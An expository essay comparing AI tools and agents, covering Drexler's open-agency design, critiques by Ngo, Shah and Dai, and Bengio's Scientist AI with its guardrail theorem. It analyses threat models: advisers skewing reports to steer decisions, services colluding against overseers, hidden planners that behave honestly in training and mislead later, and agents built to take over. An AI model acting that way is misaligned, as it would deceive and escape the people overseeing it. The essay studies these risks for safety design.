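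Most AI experiments run on computers, so they are well suited to running without a human in the loop. Branwen's 2016 examples were programs that tuned other programs, but AI is now used much more broadly in AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at tasks with clearly defined goals roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of this acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. This supports Branwen's expectation that AI would speed up AI development, but it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if people approved each experiment.

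### A forklift and its driver

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Branwen in 2023. He agreed that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he didn't insist on keeping a human in every loop, but he disagreed about where intelligence comes from. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous, fixed body of text. Barak estimated that this stage took 99.9% of the training computation for a model like GPT-3.5. A small amount of further training then turned the predictor into a chatbot, and people could turn it into an agent in much the same way. He called the predictor an "intelligence forklift" because it supplies most of the intelligence for whatever system people attach to it.

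His reason was that training a large model takes trillions of small corrections, and he thought no developer could get that many by having the model act and then wait for a reward. At one second per action, 3.6 trillion actions in a row would take about 114,000 years. Training on text avoids this delay and corrects the model at every word, whereas a reward may come only once, at the end of a long attempt. Branwen himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

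If Barak is right, a tool costs almost as much to build as an agent. The toolmaker leaves out only the thin layer that makes the system an agent, and may still have a product that is nearly as intelligent. But anyone else can add that layer cheaply. One response to Barak was that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent, and that competition pushes them to do so.

Reinforcement learning's share of training has grown since then. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 after using reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, and other developers followed. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed reinforcement learning using about as much computation as the training on text. Barak's 99.9% no longer describes such a model. Developers can also avoid the long wait for rewards, at least where a computer can check the answer. A million copies working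 in parallel at one action per second would complete 3.6 trillion actions in about 42 days.

A thin layer of reinforcement learning can also matter more than its share of the computation suggests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn a model trained on text into R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. The model's score on a hard high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and by DeepSeek's figures the extra training took only about 4% as much computing time as the original training. It makes little difference to a buyer choosing between the two models whether the extra training created the skill or, as Barak could reasonably answer, brought out a skill that was mostly there already.

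So the growth of reinforcement learning weakens Barak's account of how developers make the best models, and supports Branwen's view that models benefit from learning from their own attempts. But it doesn't undermine Barak's distinction between intelligence and agency. R1-Zero learned by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, and someone could use the resulting model purely as an adviser. Developers who want AI that only advises now have to choose between giving up this training and using a model that learned by pursuing results. Bengio's Scientist AI is an attempt to do without this training, and whether it can compete is a question for later.

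### What clients would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents do whole jobs that people have paid for. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files and had to produce the finished work. Human judges compared it with what the professional had delivered. An agent succeeded if its work was at least as good and a reasonable client would have accepted it.

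In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about 6 of the 230 that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, which would be about 95 of the 230. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same table.

These results measure ability, but they also bear on demand because people pay for this work. A client who needs an animation will value a finished one much more than suggestions for making it. An agent that can deliver it for less than a freelancer charges will find customers.

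The index's scores are limited evidence about autonomy. The agents worked from start to finish without anyone approving each step, so they must have handled some setbacks alone. But Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that required dealing with people, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Every brief contained enough information to finish the job. An agent could score 100% without negotiating with a supplier or recovering from a client's change of mind, which are the obstacles that make outcome search necessary in long projects.

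The agents' work also needed a human decision before it took effect. A client has to accept a building design before it is used, for example, so a client could buy all this work and still approve every finished product. One review for each 11.5-hour project is a much lighter burden than one review every five seconds. The index doesn't test the economic claim directly, which would require comparing the cost and quality of the agent's work with those of a freelancer who used the same model as an adviser.

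When only 41.3% of the work is good enough, clients also have a selfish reason to keep checking it. That reason fades as agents improve. If 99 deliveries in 100 were fine, a client would find problems so rarely that checking would seem a waste of money. The remaining failures might be harmless, or they might include the honest-looking analysis with the bad reactions left out. Competition leads clients to drop the reviewer once failures are rare, even if those failures are no less serious.

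### Could rules offset the pressure?

Branwen expected regulation and fear of disaster to slow the adoption of agents in some places, though he thought the pressure to adopt them would always be there. How well a rule against agents holds depends partly on whether it binds every competitor. Drug companies already wait for regulators' approval before they sell a medicine, and this puts them at little disadvantage against each other because they all have to wait. An army that holds off on using agents can't count on its enemies to do the same.

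In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would change the terms of competition. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

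The bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

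These five traits concern what a system can do, and acting without approval isn't one of them. An oracle that could explain how to build a better AI might fall under the ban even if it only answered questions. So might a tool that performed as well as people across many subjects. The bill would hold back the most capable agents, but it would not give developers much reason to build an equally capable tool instead. It offsets the pressure Branwen describes mainly by stopping the race for everyone it covers.

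Reason objects that the bill would stop far more than superintelligence. The sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate research, abilities that would make those models illegal. A supporter could reply that a precursor test is meant to catch such models, because a ban that waited for superintelligence would come too late. Even so, a ban this broad would sacrifice more of AI's benefits and be harder to pass. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

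A national law also doesn't bind foreign competitors. The sponsors want the US to seek international agreements and use export controls, but some people in the industry told Casar that until such an agreement exists, they oppose a mandatory pause at home, according to Roll Call.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, makes a proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that is closer to the tool-or-agent question. He wants developers to avoid combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, though a system could still have two of them. An expert adviser on every subject would be general and intelligent, but people would make the decisions. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. The drug company could use an adviser to design its trial and a separate, narrow agent to book the hospital rooms.

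Unlike the Sanders and Casar bill, this would leave a market for very capable tools. But autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add afterwards. A short program can turn an adviser into an agent by running the question-and-action loop that Bengio and colleagues described. A rule that applied only to developers would not cover customers who wrote that program themselves. Companies that obeyed the rule would give up the most on the projects that best support the usefulness premise, such as curing cancer at thirty times the present speed, because those projects need all three properties at once. They would give up much less on jobs that a narrow agent can do, or where a reviewer has time to read the plan.

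## Could a set of limited AI services do the work of one general agent?

Aguirre would split some jobs between an adviser and a narrow agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people could get everything they want from advanced AI by dividing the work in roughly this way. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he calls the arrangement comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded job with a fixed amount of time and computing, then stops.

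### General ability without a general agent

Drexler's standard example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is to turn one text into another. If developers score it on translation quality and computing use, any computing it uses to make plans about the outside world lowers its score. Drexler concludes that optimizing such a system harder should make it more focused, and that it can know a great deal about people without having any goals that concern them.

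Even a thousand limited services would leave some jobs uncovered, so Drexler includes services that build other services. If a hospital needs a system to read a new kind of scan, development services work out what the doctors want, train a system, test it and improve it as users report back. The collection can then take on any job, although no single service can. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", without implying an agent. He treats agents as products that the services build.

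Drexler treats AI research the same way. It consists of many separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires skill at everything. As AI takes over these jobs one by one, each improvement speeds up the others. Progress could become extremely fast without any single system having to rewrite itself or hold a lasting goal about the world. Drexler thinks this basic research needs little supervision because the applications that affect people lie outside it, and people would concentrate on supervising those applications.

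### Planning and building a water system

Drexler's 2019 report describes how AI services could design an engineering project. In a later essay, he extended the idea to choosing, building and monitoring projects, and called the arrangement an open agency. The example below follows his division of work, but its details are invented. Suppose a town of 50,000 people needs a new water supply that delivers 200 litres per person each day, or 10 million litres in total.

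| Step | Who or what does it | What stops it | Role in outcome search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | A conversational service questions the town council and writes a technical specification | The council signs the specification | Defines a good result |
| Propose | Three planning services, built on different models, design wells, reservoirs and river intakes | Each has six hours of computing and can submit five plans | Generates plans |
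| Predict | Simulation services estimate the flow, cost and health effects of each plan | They finish the 15 plans | Predicts results |
| Criticise | Other services look for errors, legal problems and effects that people would object to | A deadline for one report per plan | Checks the predictions |
| Choose | The council | A vote | Chooses by predicted result |
| Build | Separate services order pipes, schedule crews and control machinery | A budget and an end date for each contract | Runs small searches inside each contract |
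| Monitor | Services that had no part in the plan compare the results with the forecasts | A yearly report, after which the council continues, changes or ends the work | Can start a new search |

The project still involves outcome search. From the proposals to the council's vote, one party generates the plans, another predicts their effects and a third chooses between them. Each planning service also runs a smaller but complete search, in which it drafts a design, simulates it, scores it against the specification and tries again. Drexler therefore accepts that the project needs outcome search, but he denies that one system has to do all of it or retain the goal throughout.

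The council needs real options to choose between. Drexler suggests offering plans with different strengths, and dropping a plan only if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose wells would cost $40 million and last 30 years, a reservoir would cost $70 million and last 60, and a river intake would cost $75 million and last 50. The reservoir beats the river intake on both counts, so the council chooses between the reservoir and the wells, and nobody has to write a formula for how many dollars an extra year of water is worth.

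If developers scored the services that write the reports on results, those services could gain by steering the vote, as Yudkowsky warned about tool AI. Drexler's remedy is to leave the chance of adoption out of the score:

score for results = (chance the council adopts the plan) × (value if adopted)

score for advice = value if adopted

Suppose the wells are worth 10 to the town. The council has a 50% chance of adopting them after an honest report, and a 90% chance after a report that plays down the risk of drought. Under the score for results, the honest report gets 5 and the misleading one gets 9. Under the score for advice, both get 10, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading the council. He warns that competition could undo this benefit, because customers may prefer the adviser whose reports are most appealing.

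An honestly described plan can still be harmful. The wells might dry up the springs of a neighbouring village that the specification never mentioned. To catch such harms, Drexler relies on the critics, including models that predict what people would approve of. Developers could train these models on the enormous record of human reactions in news, fiction and law. Drexler acknowledges that this protection depends on how good the options and the assessments are.

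### Do large jobs come apart?

In 2019 Ngo and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, each wrote a detailed response to the report. Both found it valuable but doubted that separate services could keep up with one well-integrated system. Ngo thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, and that weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

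He used his own essay as an example of a job that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising that impression. He couldn't see how to split this between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. The water system is easier to divide, because engineers already split such projects among hydrologists, accountants and builders. Even so, somebody has to notice that a cheaper pipe makes a more distant lake worth considering.

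Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might have parts, as a brain does, but he objected to requiring that people specify or even understand them. Developers were doing better with *end-to-end training*, which trains a whole system on the final result and lets it develop its own internal divisions. Shah agreed, pointing out that computer vision and language processing had both shifted to this approach.

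In emails to Shah, Drexler replied that a unified agent must also connect its skills by some mechanism, and that the same mechanism could connect separate services. He expected skills as different as organic synthesis and ancient Greek to need few direct links. Services that often work together could train together and exchange vectors, the lists of numbers that models use internally, instead of words. Shah answered that the more tightly people join the services, the harder it becomes to tell what information each one has and whether it is misbehaving.

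Drexler's later essays have not resolved this. The open agency depends on plans that other systems and, with some caveats, people can read. But in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, he predicts that models will coordinate by exchanging vectors instead of text. A town council couldn't read a water plan written as vectors. Another service could translate it, but the council would then have to trust the translation.

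### Which costs less?

Ngo also expected a general system to be more efficient. People use the same mental abilities for most of their work, and if many services need those abilities too, building them separately for each service is wasteful. A general system could also pick up a new job quickly, without anyone training a new service.

Drexler makes the opposite case in *Orchestrating Intelligence*. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with its size multiplied by the amount of text it learns from, and developers do best to increase the text in proportion to the size. So

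training cost ∝ size²

For the cost of training one model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, because training cost grows with the square of the parameter count, and (500/50)² = 100. Together the smaller models would have 5 trillion parameters for storing specialist knowledge, ten times as many as the large model. Each would also be much cheaper to run.

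This arithmetic favours specialists too much, because all 100 models need language and basic reasoning and would each store a lot of the same knowledge. Developers can avoid the waste by training one general model and adapting copies of it, but then a general system does much of the work, as Ngo expected. Drexler adds that building specialists requires someone to find experts in each field, collect the data and check the results. He says capital has been easier to get than the time and coordination this takes, so developers have mostly scaled up general models. He expects AI assistance to remove much of this obstacle.

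### Could the whole behave like an agent?

Drexler argues that even a collection of goal-pursuing services need not have a goal of its own. Suppose three services vote on the water plans, with these rankings:

- wells, reservoir, river
- reservoir, river, wells
- river, wells, reservoir

The group prefers wells to the reservoir, the reservoir to the river, and the river to wells, each by two votes to one. No way of scoring the three options fits those preferences, so the group isn't maximizing anything. This is somewhat reassuring about a collection of services that nobody has organized around a single aim, but an owner can easily give it one.

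Ngo expected companies to do just that. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, the company has little reason to keep her. The company's AI services might then all work toward an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats. But he argues in his report that the pressure to hand over such decisions is weak. Speed can decide the outcome in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but strategy usually allows time to think. An AI that could make excellent decisions could instead offer excellent options, and even a leader in a hurry could choose from a short list.

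Shah took a similar view, and Ngo replied that a person who only checks an AI's strategy has about as much say as a board of directors over a chief executive. Shah thought that was still significant control. Drexler's argument is strong for a water system, where the decision can wait a month, but weaker wherever Branwen's point about the disadvantage of waiting for people applies.

The six-hour limit on how long the planning services run doesn't restrict how far ahead they can plan. A service could still write a thirty-year plan in which the water company buys the rights to every river in the region. Wei Dai, who debated the report with Shah, asked why a service with a time limit couldn't produce a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might stop it. Shah conceded the point but said the dangerous steps would then belong to the plan rather than the service. That seemed to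 him easier to deal with, though he struggled to say why. One advantage he identified was that people could inspect the plan before anything acted on it, whereas a unified agent might hide its plan.

The services might also cooperate against the people they work for. Drexler says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the start of 2026, that collusion requires a shared improper goal, whereas an open agency gives its parts opposing jobs. Planners compete with each other, and critics look for faults in their plans. The system can then be trustworthy even if some of its parts are not.

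How much safety this adds depends on how different the critics are. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1³ = 0.001

or one harmful plan in 1,000. But suppose the critics are copies of one model, and half of what each one misses falls in a blind spot they all share. Then at least 5% of harmful plans get past all three, 50 times as many, and more copies would barely help. This can happen without any collusion, so Drexler's insistence on diverse models is an essential part of the design.

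Nothing in the design prevents someone from combining the services into a general agent. Dai suggested that someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, give the pair internet access, and remove the features that let people review the plans. Drexler accepts that services would make dangerous general agents easier to build, and thinks someone probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have used AI services to set up strong defences.

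Dai asked why anyone would wait for that if building an agent quickly might let them take over the world. Drexler argues in his report that general agents offer no compelling value over services, but this doesn't protect against someone who disagrees. The defence also requires countries to cooperate. Shah guessed there was perhaps a 5% chance of getting both powerful services and the coordination needed to control later agents, and said he had made the number up.

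### What developers built instead

Drexler expected developers to build AI systems from many parts, and some of the most capable research systems are built this way. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Drexler was also right that AI could speed up AI research by taking over parts of the work. METR estimated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, and that speedup doesn't depend on any model rewriting itself.

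Drexler did not foresee how much a single model would be able to do. When his report came out, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the early language model GPT-2, he pictured a specialised system for each job. One language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. Claude Fable 5.2 also handled projects from many fields on the Remote Labor Index, which is closer to what Ngo expected than to a separate service for each job. In 2025 Drexler admitted that he had "no idea" how strong and general such models could be. He had also argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, but in 2023 he wrote that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively.

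Drexler's open agency proposal can use general models because it divides roles instead of abilities. He says one very capable model could in principle fill any role, or all of them. This makes the proposal much closer to current products, but less safe than the original. A system that can only simulate water flow cannot plan a takeover, however badly its training went. A general model doing the same job may be able to, so safety depends more on what the surrounding system lets it see and do.

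Among current products, large teams of AI agents come closest to an open agency. A lead model divides a job among other agents, which may be copies of itself, and combines their work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler counts the spread of these systems as evidence for his model, because they organise bounded tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. He is judging his own forecast, and the outside article he quotes on the trend dates from February 2024.

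The agents that do the pieces resemble services, since each has a limited job and stops when it is done. The lead model is harder to classify as a service. Ngo warned in 2019 that an overseer able to combine services for any task would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods, so it could become the dangerous agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Shah thought developers could build the overseer from bounded services too. Drexler raised a related concern in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, writing that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own.

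When a team of models works from start to finish without interruption, its lead model also chooses between plans, which is the council's job in the water project. Drexler's separation of planning from deciding makes the team safer, but developers can leave it out and still get the productivity that comes from his division of labour. A company that wants both has to keep paying for the separation.

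About two years after his first response, Shah made a forecast that fits these products better than Drexler's original picture does. He expected people to use structured systems for the hardest tasks at first, then replace them with integrated ones as data and computing power grew, while structured systems moved on to still harder tasks. Since then, single models have taken over many jobs that once needed several specialised programs, and developers use groups of those models for larger projects.

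Other agents interact without anyone having organised them as a team. Clark (2026), in an issue of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 443*, describes parts of the internet filling up with AI systems that run social media accounts or direct other agents, and that talk to one another. Drexler's answer to collusion assumes that a designer has given the systems opposing roles and limited their communication, but no single designer can do that on the open internet. Drexler warned in his 2019 report that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he called for research on the conditions that would prevent this.

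## Can an AI learn to predict without learning to want anything?

Drexler's town council chooses between plans by reading forecasts of their effects. If the forecasts come from a general model with aims of its own, the model could skew them toward the plan that serves those aims. In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a proposal, called Scientist AI, for training a model that forecasts well and has no such aims. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, that June with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

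The central part of the design is the Predictor, which takes a statement and any background information and gives the probability that the statement is true. It does only the prediction step of outcome search. If it could predict as well as the best agents without trying to bring anything about, at least part of what makes outcome search useful could be separated from the danger.

### Knowledge without preferences

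The design is modelled on physics. As Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI*, gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way no matter who is sleeping underneath. A good physics simulation would predict where the apple lands without favouring any answer, and LawZero wants a neural network that does the same for medicine, politics and human behaviour.

The design starts from the three parts of agency described earlier: affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. Here, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome over another, all else being equal. A program that classifies medical scans as healthy or diseased has no such preference if it is trained only to fit the evidence, but it acquires one if its developers count every missed disease twice during training.

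LawZero limits an AI's affordances (its means of acting on the world) and its goal-directedness, but not its intelligence, because its intelligence makes it useful. Without affordances, even a highly intelligent system can't act on its goals, and without goals, it has no reason to use its affordances toward any particular end. Bengio and colleagues think removing either one would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. They limit both because agency comes in degrees and one of the limits might fail.

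The Predictor's only affordance is to output a probability, and each question has just one correct probability, so an accurate Predictor has no room to pick the answer it likes. Contradictory questions are an exception. The probability of Y given X is

P(X and Y) / P(X)

and if X is impossible, this is 0/0, so any answer fits. The 2025 design therefore rejects such questions. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to carry out a plan across many answers.

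Removing goal-directedness is the harder part, because current training can give models goals in two ways. Language models learn from text that people wrote to persuade, sell or defend themselves, and they may imitate the writers' motives along with the text. Developers then reward models for answers that please people or complete tasks. LawZero changes both the training data and the reward.

### From "someone said it" to "it is true"

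Training begins with *contextualisation*, which means rewriting each piece of text as a true statement. If a forum post reads "The Earth is flat", the training data would instead contain something like "A member of this forum wrote on 3 March 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true whatever the shape of the Earth. Claims in scientific papers are also recorded as claims. Only direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven theorems are stated as facts, with no speaker attached.

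*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said this, and the Predictor would have to judge separately whether it is true. This would help with the drug company from earlier, whose press releases would count only as claims. It would help less if the company had left the bad reactions out of its trial data, because the remaining measurements could all be correct and still mislead.

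Next, a second network called the *Explainer* generates statements that might explain each record. Statisticians call these latent variables because nobody observes them directly. For the forum post, it might generate "The writer is joking" or "The forum expels people who disagree". It must also generate "The Earth is flat", since one possible reason for saying something is that it's true. The Predictor then gives each statement a probability.

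This requirement addresses a shortage of data. Outside mathematics and science, almost every record is a claim, so a Predictor that only learned from the records might become good at guessing what people say and never learn to judge whether they are right. Having to estimate the probability that a claim is true gives it practice at judging. Bengio and colleagues expect it to rely heavily on facts about the world, because one fact can explain many records. For example, the Earth being round explains satellite photographs, the curved shadow on the Moon during an eclipse, and sailors' reports of a ship's hull disappearing before its mast.

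### Fitting the probabilities

The target for all these probabilities is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability a perfect reasoner would give after starting with some initial beliefs and taking all the data into account. The updating rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the statement is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Some invented numbers show what this does to "The Earth is flat". Start with even odds, which is generous. The data include 1,000 forum pages that assert it. Most of them copy one another, and the forum would probably exist on a round Earth too, so suppose the whole collection is only twice as likely if the Earth is flat. The data also include ten independent measurements, each 100 times less likely if the Earth is flat. The odds become

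1 × 2 × (1/100)^10 = 2 × 10⁻²⁰

or about one in 50 billion billion. A million more copies of the pages would hardly change this. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast it with an ordinary language model, which would learn to say that the Earth is flat if enough of the internet said so.

Attaching a speaker to each claim doesn't do this by itself. If the Predictor treated the 1,000 pages as independent, each doubling the odds, the pages would multiply the odds by 2^1000, or about 10^301, and overwhelm the measurements. To get the right answer, the Predictor has to infer that the pages have a common source.

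The initial beliefs assign higher probabilities to simpler theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and colleagues argue that this also makes theories with a hidden agenda less likely, because the agenda takes extra bits to describe and doesn't help explain the data.

The posterior also averages over every theory that fits the data. Suppose two theories were equally likely before a medicine trial and explain its results equally well, but one implies that 1% of patients will suffer liver damage and the other implies 21%. Averaging them puts a patient's risk at 11%. Ordinary training might instead produce a model that relies on just one of the theories and gives its figure with confidence. For a system that warns of harm, the average is safer than a confident 1%.

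Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, because that would mean considering every possible theory. The Predictor is a neural network that approximates it, either in one quick step or by averaging over several sets of hidden statements from the Explainer. The training *loss* measures how far the network's answers are from the posterior. It is zero only when every answer matches, so more computing power should bring the answers closer.

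### No reward for changing the world

The remaining rule, *consequence invariance*, is that training must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. This rules out reinforcement learning based on real outcomes and some methods that look harmless.

Suppose developers release two versions of a Predictor and keep the one whose forecasts prove more accurate. One version forecasts a shortage of a common drug. Pharmacies read the forecast and stock up, which causes the shortage. The forecast has proved accurate, so the developers keep that version. If they repeat this often enough, they will select Predictors that make the world match their forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow developers to choose between versions only by how well each fits a fixed set of data. Events after release can enter the data for a later training run as ordinary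 records.

The Predictor can still forecast consequences under this rule. It can learn to answer "What would happen if the company hid the bad reactions?", as long as training scores the answer by how closely it matches the posterior and not by what people do after reading it. But developers also have to follow the rule outside the training run. A company that kept retraining until its customers liked the Predictor would be selecting for consequences again.

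Accuracy alone can't replace this rule, as an example from the 2026 paper shows. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step. The Predictor announces the chance that it will move up, and if the announced chance is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the actual chance. A Predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the number was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above 5. This would push the number toward 5, even though every announced probability was correct.

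To exclude this, Bengio and colleagues turn the rule into a symmetry. Take futures that were equally likely beforehand and swap them, leaving the past alone. A Predictor with no preference should give the same answers, swapped in the same way. In the example, the swap exchanges up and down. Write b(z) for the announced chance of moving up from z, minus 1/2. Then

b(−z) = −b(z)

Driving the number toward 5 means pushing it up from both 3 and −3, so b(3) and b(−3) would both be positive, which is impossible under the equation. But driving it toward 0 means pushing it down from 3 and up from −3, which is consistent with the equation. The symmetry rules out some kinds of steering but not others. How much it rules out in the real world depends on how many such swaps exist and how many of them can be expressed in a question. Bengio and colleagues say they have not analysed this.

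They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A half-trained Predictor generally won't, because its errors will be lopsided. They therefore apply the symmetry to the training process, which must treat two Predictors the same if they differ only by such a swap. Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident before it gets close to the posterior.

### How likely is a dangerous accident?

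The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits that chance. It assumes that people use the Predictor behind a *guardrail*, a check that withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of a harm the designers have specified, such as the system escaping human oversight.

A Predictor is *dangerous* if, even with the guardrail, its answers over the whole period of use raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. For example, suppose the chance of harm is one in a million with a system that never answers, and the designers will accept at most a doubling of the odds. A Predictor that raises the chance to three in a million is dangerous.

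Now group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous Predictors in any band.

At every stage of training,

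chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones up to 1,000 times more common. The chance is then at most

1,000 × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. But if C_bad were near 10¹², the limit would be about 1. Every probability is at most 1, so the theorem would tell us nothing.

The proof is short. Within each band, training can raise the share of dangerous Predictors to at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed that figure either. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebra given the limit on C_bad, so the case for safety depends on their reasons for thinking that C_bad and R_shell are small.

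#### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Their reason for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be

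0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio (2025) made the same point with the game of Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins about once in 10^200 games.

These figures depend almost entirely on assuming independence. The theorem doesn't make that assumption, and the paper uses the chatbot figure only as an illustration. But errors in a neural network often share a cause. Suppose one random network in 1,000 tended to rate flattering messages as harmless, and this was enough to let all 10,000 through. R_shell would then be at least 1/1,000, and a C_bad of 1,000 would make the limit useless.

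Bengio and colleagues expect an error that broad to raise the loss, which would put the Predictor in a worse band that training should leave behind. The main theorem can't use this, because R_shell comes from the worst band of all. A finer version in an appendix treats each band separately. In simplified form,

share of dangerous Predictors in a band ≤ e^(A − B)

B measures how rare the harmful pattern of errors is, and it grows with the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ. A combines whatever makes the pattern more common, including a lopsided starting point, the number of different patterns that would cause the harm, and any clues that lead training toward them. If A is 20 and B is 100, the share is at most e^−80, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. If errors come in clusters and B is only 10, the formula gives e^10, which sets no limit because a share can't exceed 1.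 According to the appendix, B can collapse in this way.

#### Would training seek them out?

The argument for a small C_bad is that a dangerous Predictor is like a needle in a haystack. To find it, training would need a signal that gets stronger as it gets closer, and under consequence invariance there is no such signal. Training does find other things that are extremely rare among random networks, such as the ability to predict well, but only because reducing the loss leads toward them.

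This is a good reason to expect a smaller C_bad than reinforcement learning on real outcomes would give. It doesn't show that C_bad is small, because training might favour something that tends to come with danger. For instance, the easiest way to predict a cunning person might be to develop a planner that could also serve other ends. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether the information that steers training also distinguishes dangerous Predictors from others with similar loss. If it does, C_bad could be large.

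The paper also offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt all this. With enough computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior, so its guardrail would be as good as the posterior's. This argument doesn't require a limit on C_bad, but no real system has unlimited computing power.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. If that were right, this part of AI would show the opposite of what the inseparability premise predicts. The conclusion is partly right, because a harmful plan would need coordinated lies, which would also be errors, and training penalises errors. But a small training loss doesn't guarantee safety when only a few answers matter, because those few could still be wrong.

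### A planner inside the Predictor

AI safety researchers have long worried that a network might develop a hidden planner with its own aim because planning helps the network score well, much as evolution produced people who want things other than descendants. Such a planner might answer honestly during training and mislead people later.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their theorem applies whatever the source of the dangerous errors. A planner that wanted to cause harm would have to understate the risk in many answers, each departing from the posterior. They also require training to include plenty of questions about harm, so that errors on those questions raise the loss. When the Predictor uses the Explainer, it assigns a probability to each step of the reasoning, and training penalises inconsistent steps. A planner would have to reveal its aim in that reasoning or distort the reasoning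 to hide it.

This reply works best for harms that take a long campaign. The paper deliberately leaves out harm that could easily follow from a single mistaken prediction. Yudkowsky's example, in which a laboratory asks whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is safe, is closer to that case. If the laboratory asks only once, one wrong answer could be enough to cause harm, and it would add almost nothing to the average loss.

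### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even an honest Predictor can face a question with several correct answers. Suppose people ask for the chance that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. If the system announces 5%, the customers stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it announces 90%, they panic and the chance is 90%. An answer q is consistent when

q = chance of the event if the system announces q

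and both 5% and 90% qualify. A Predictor that was free to choose could decide whether the bank survived.

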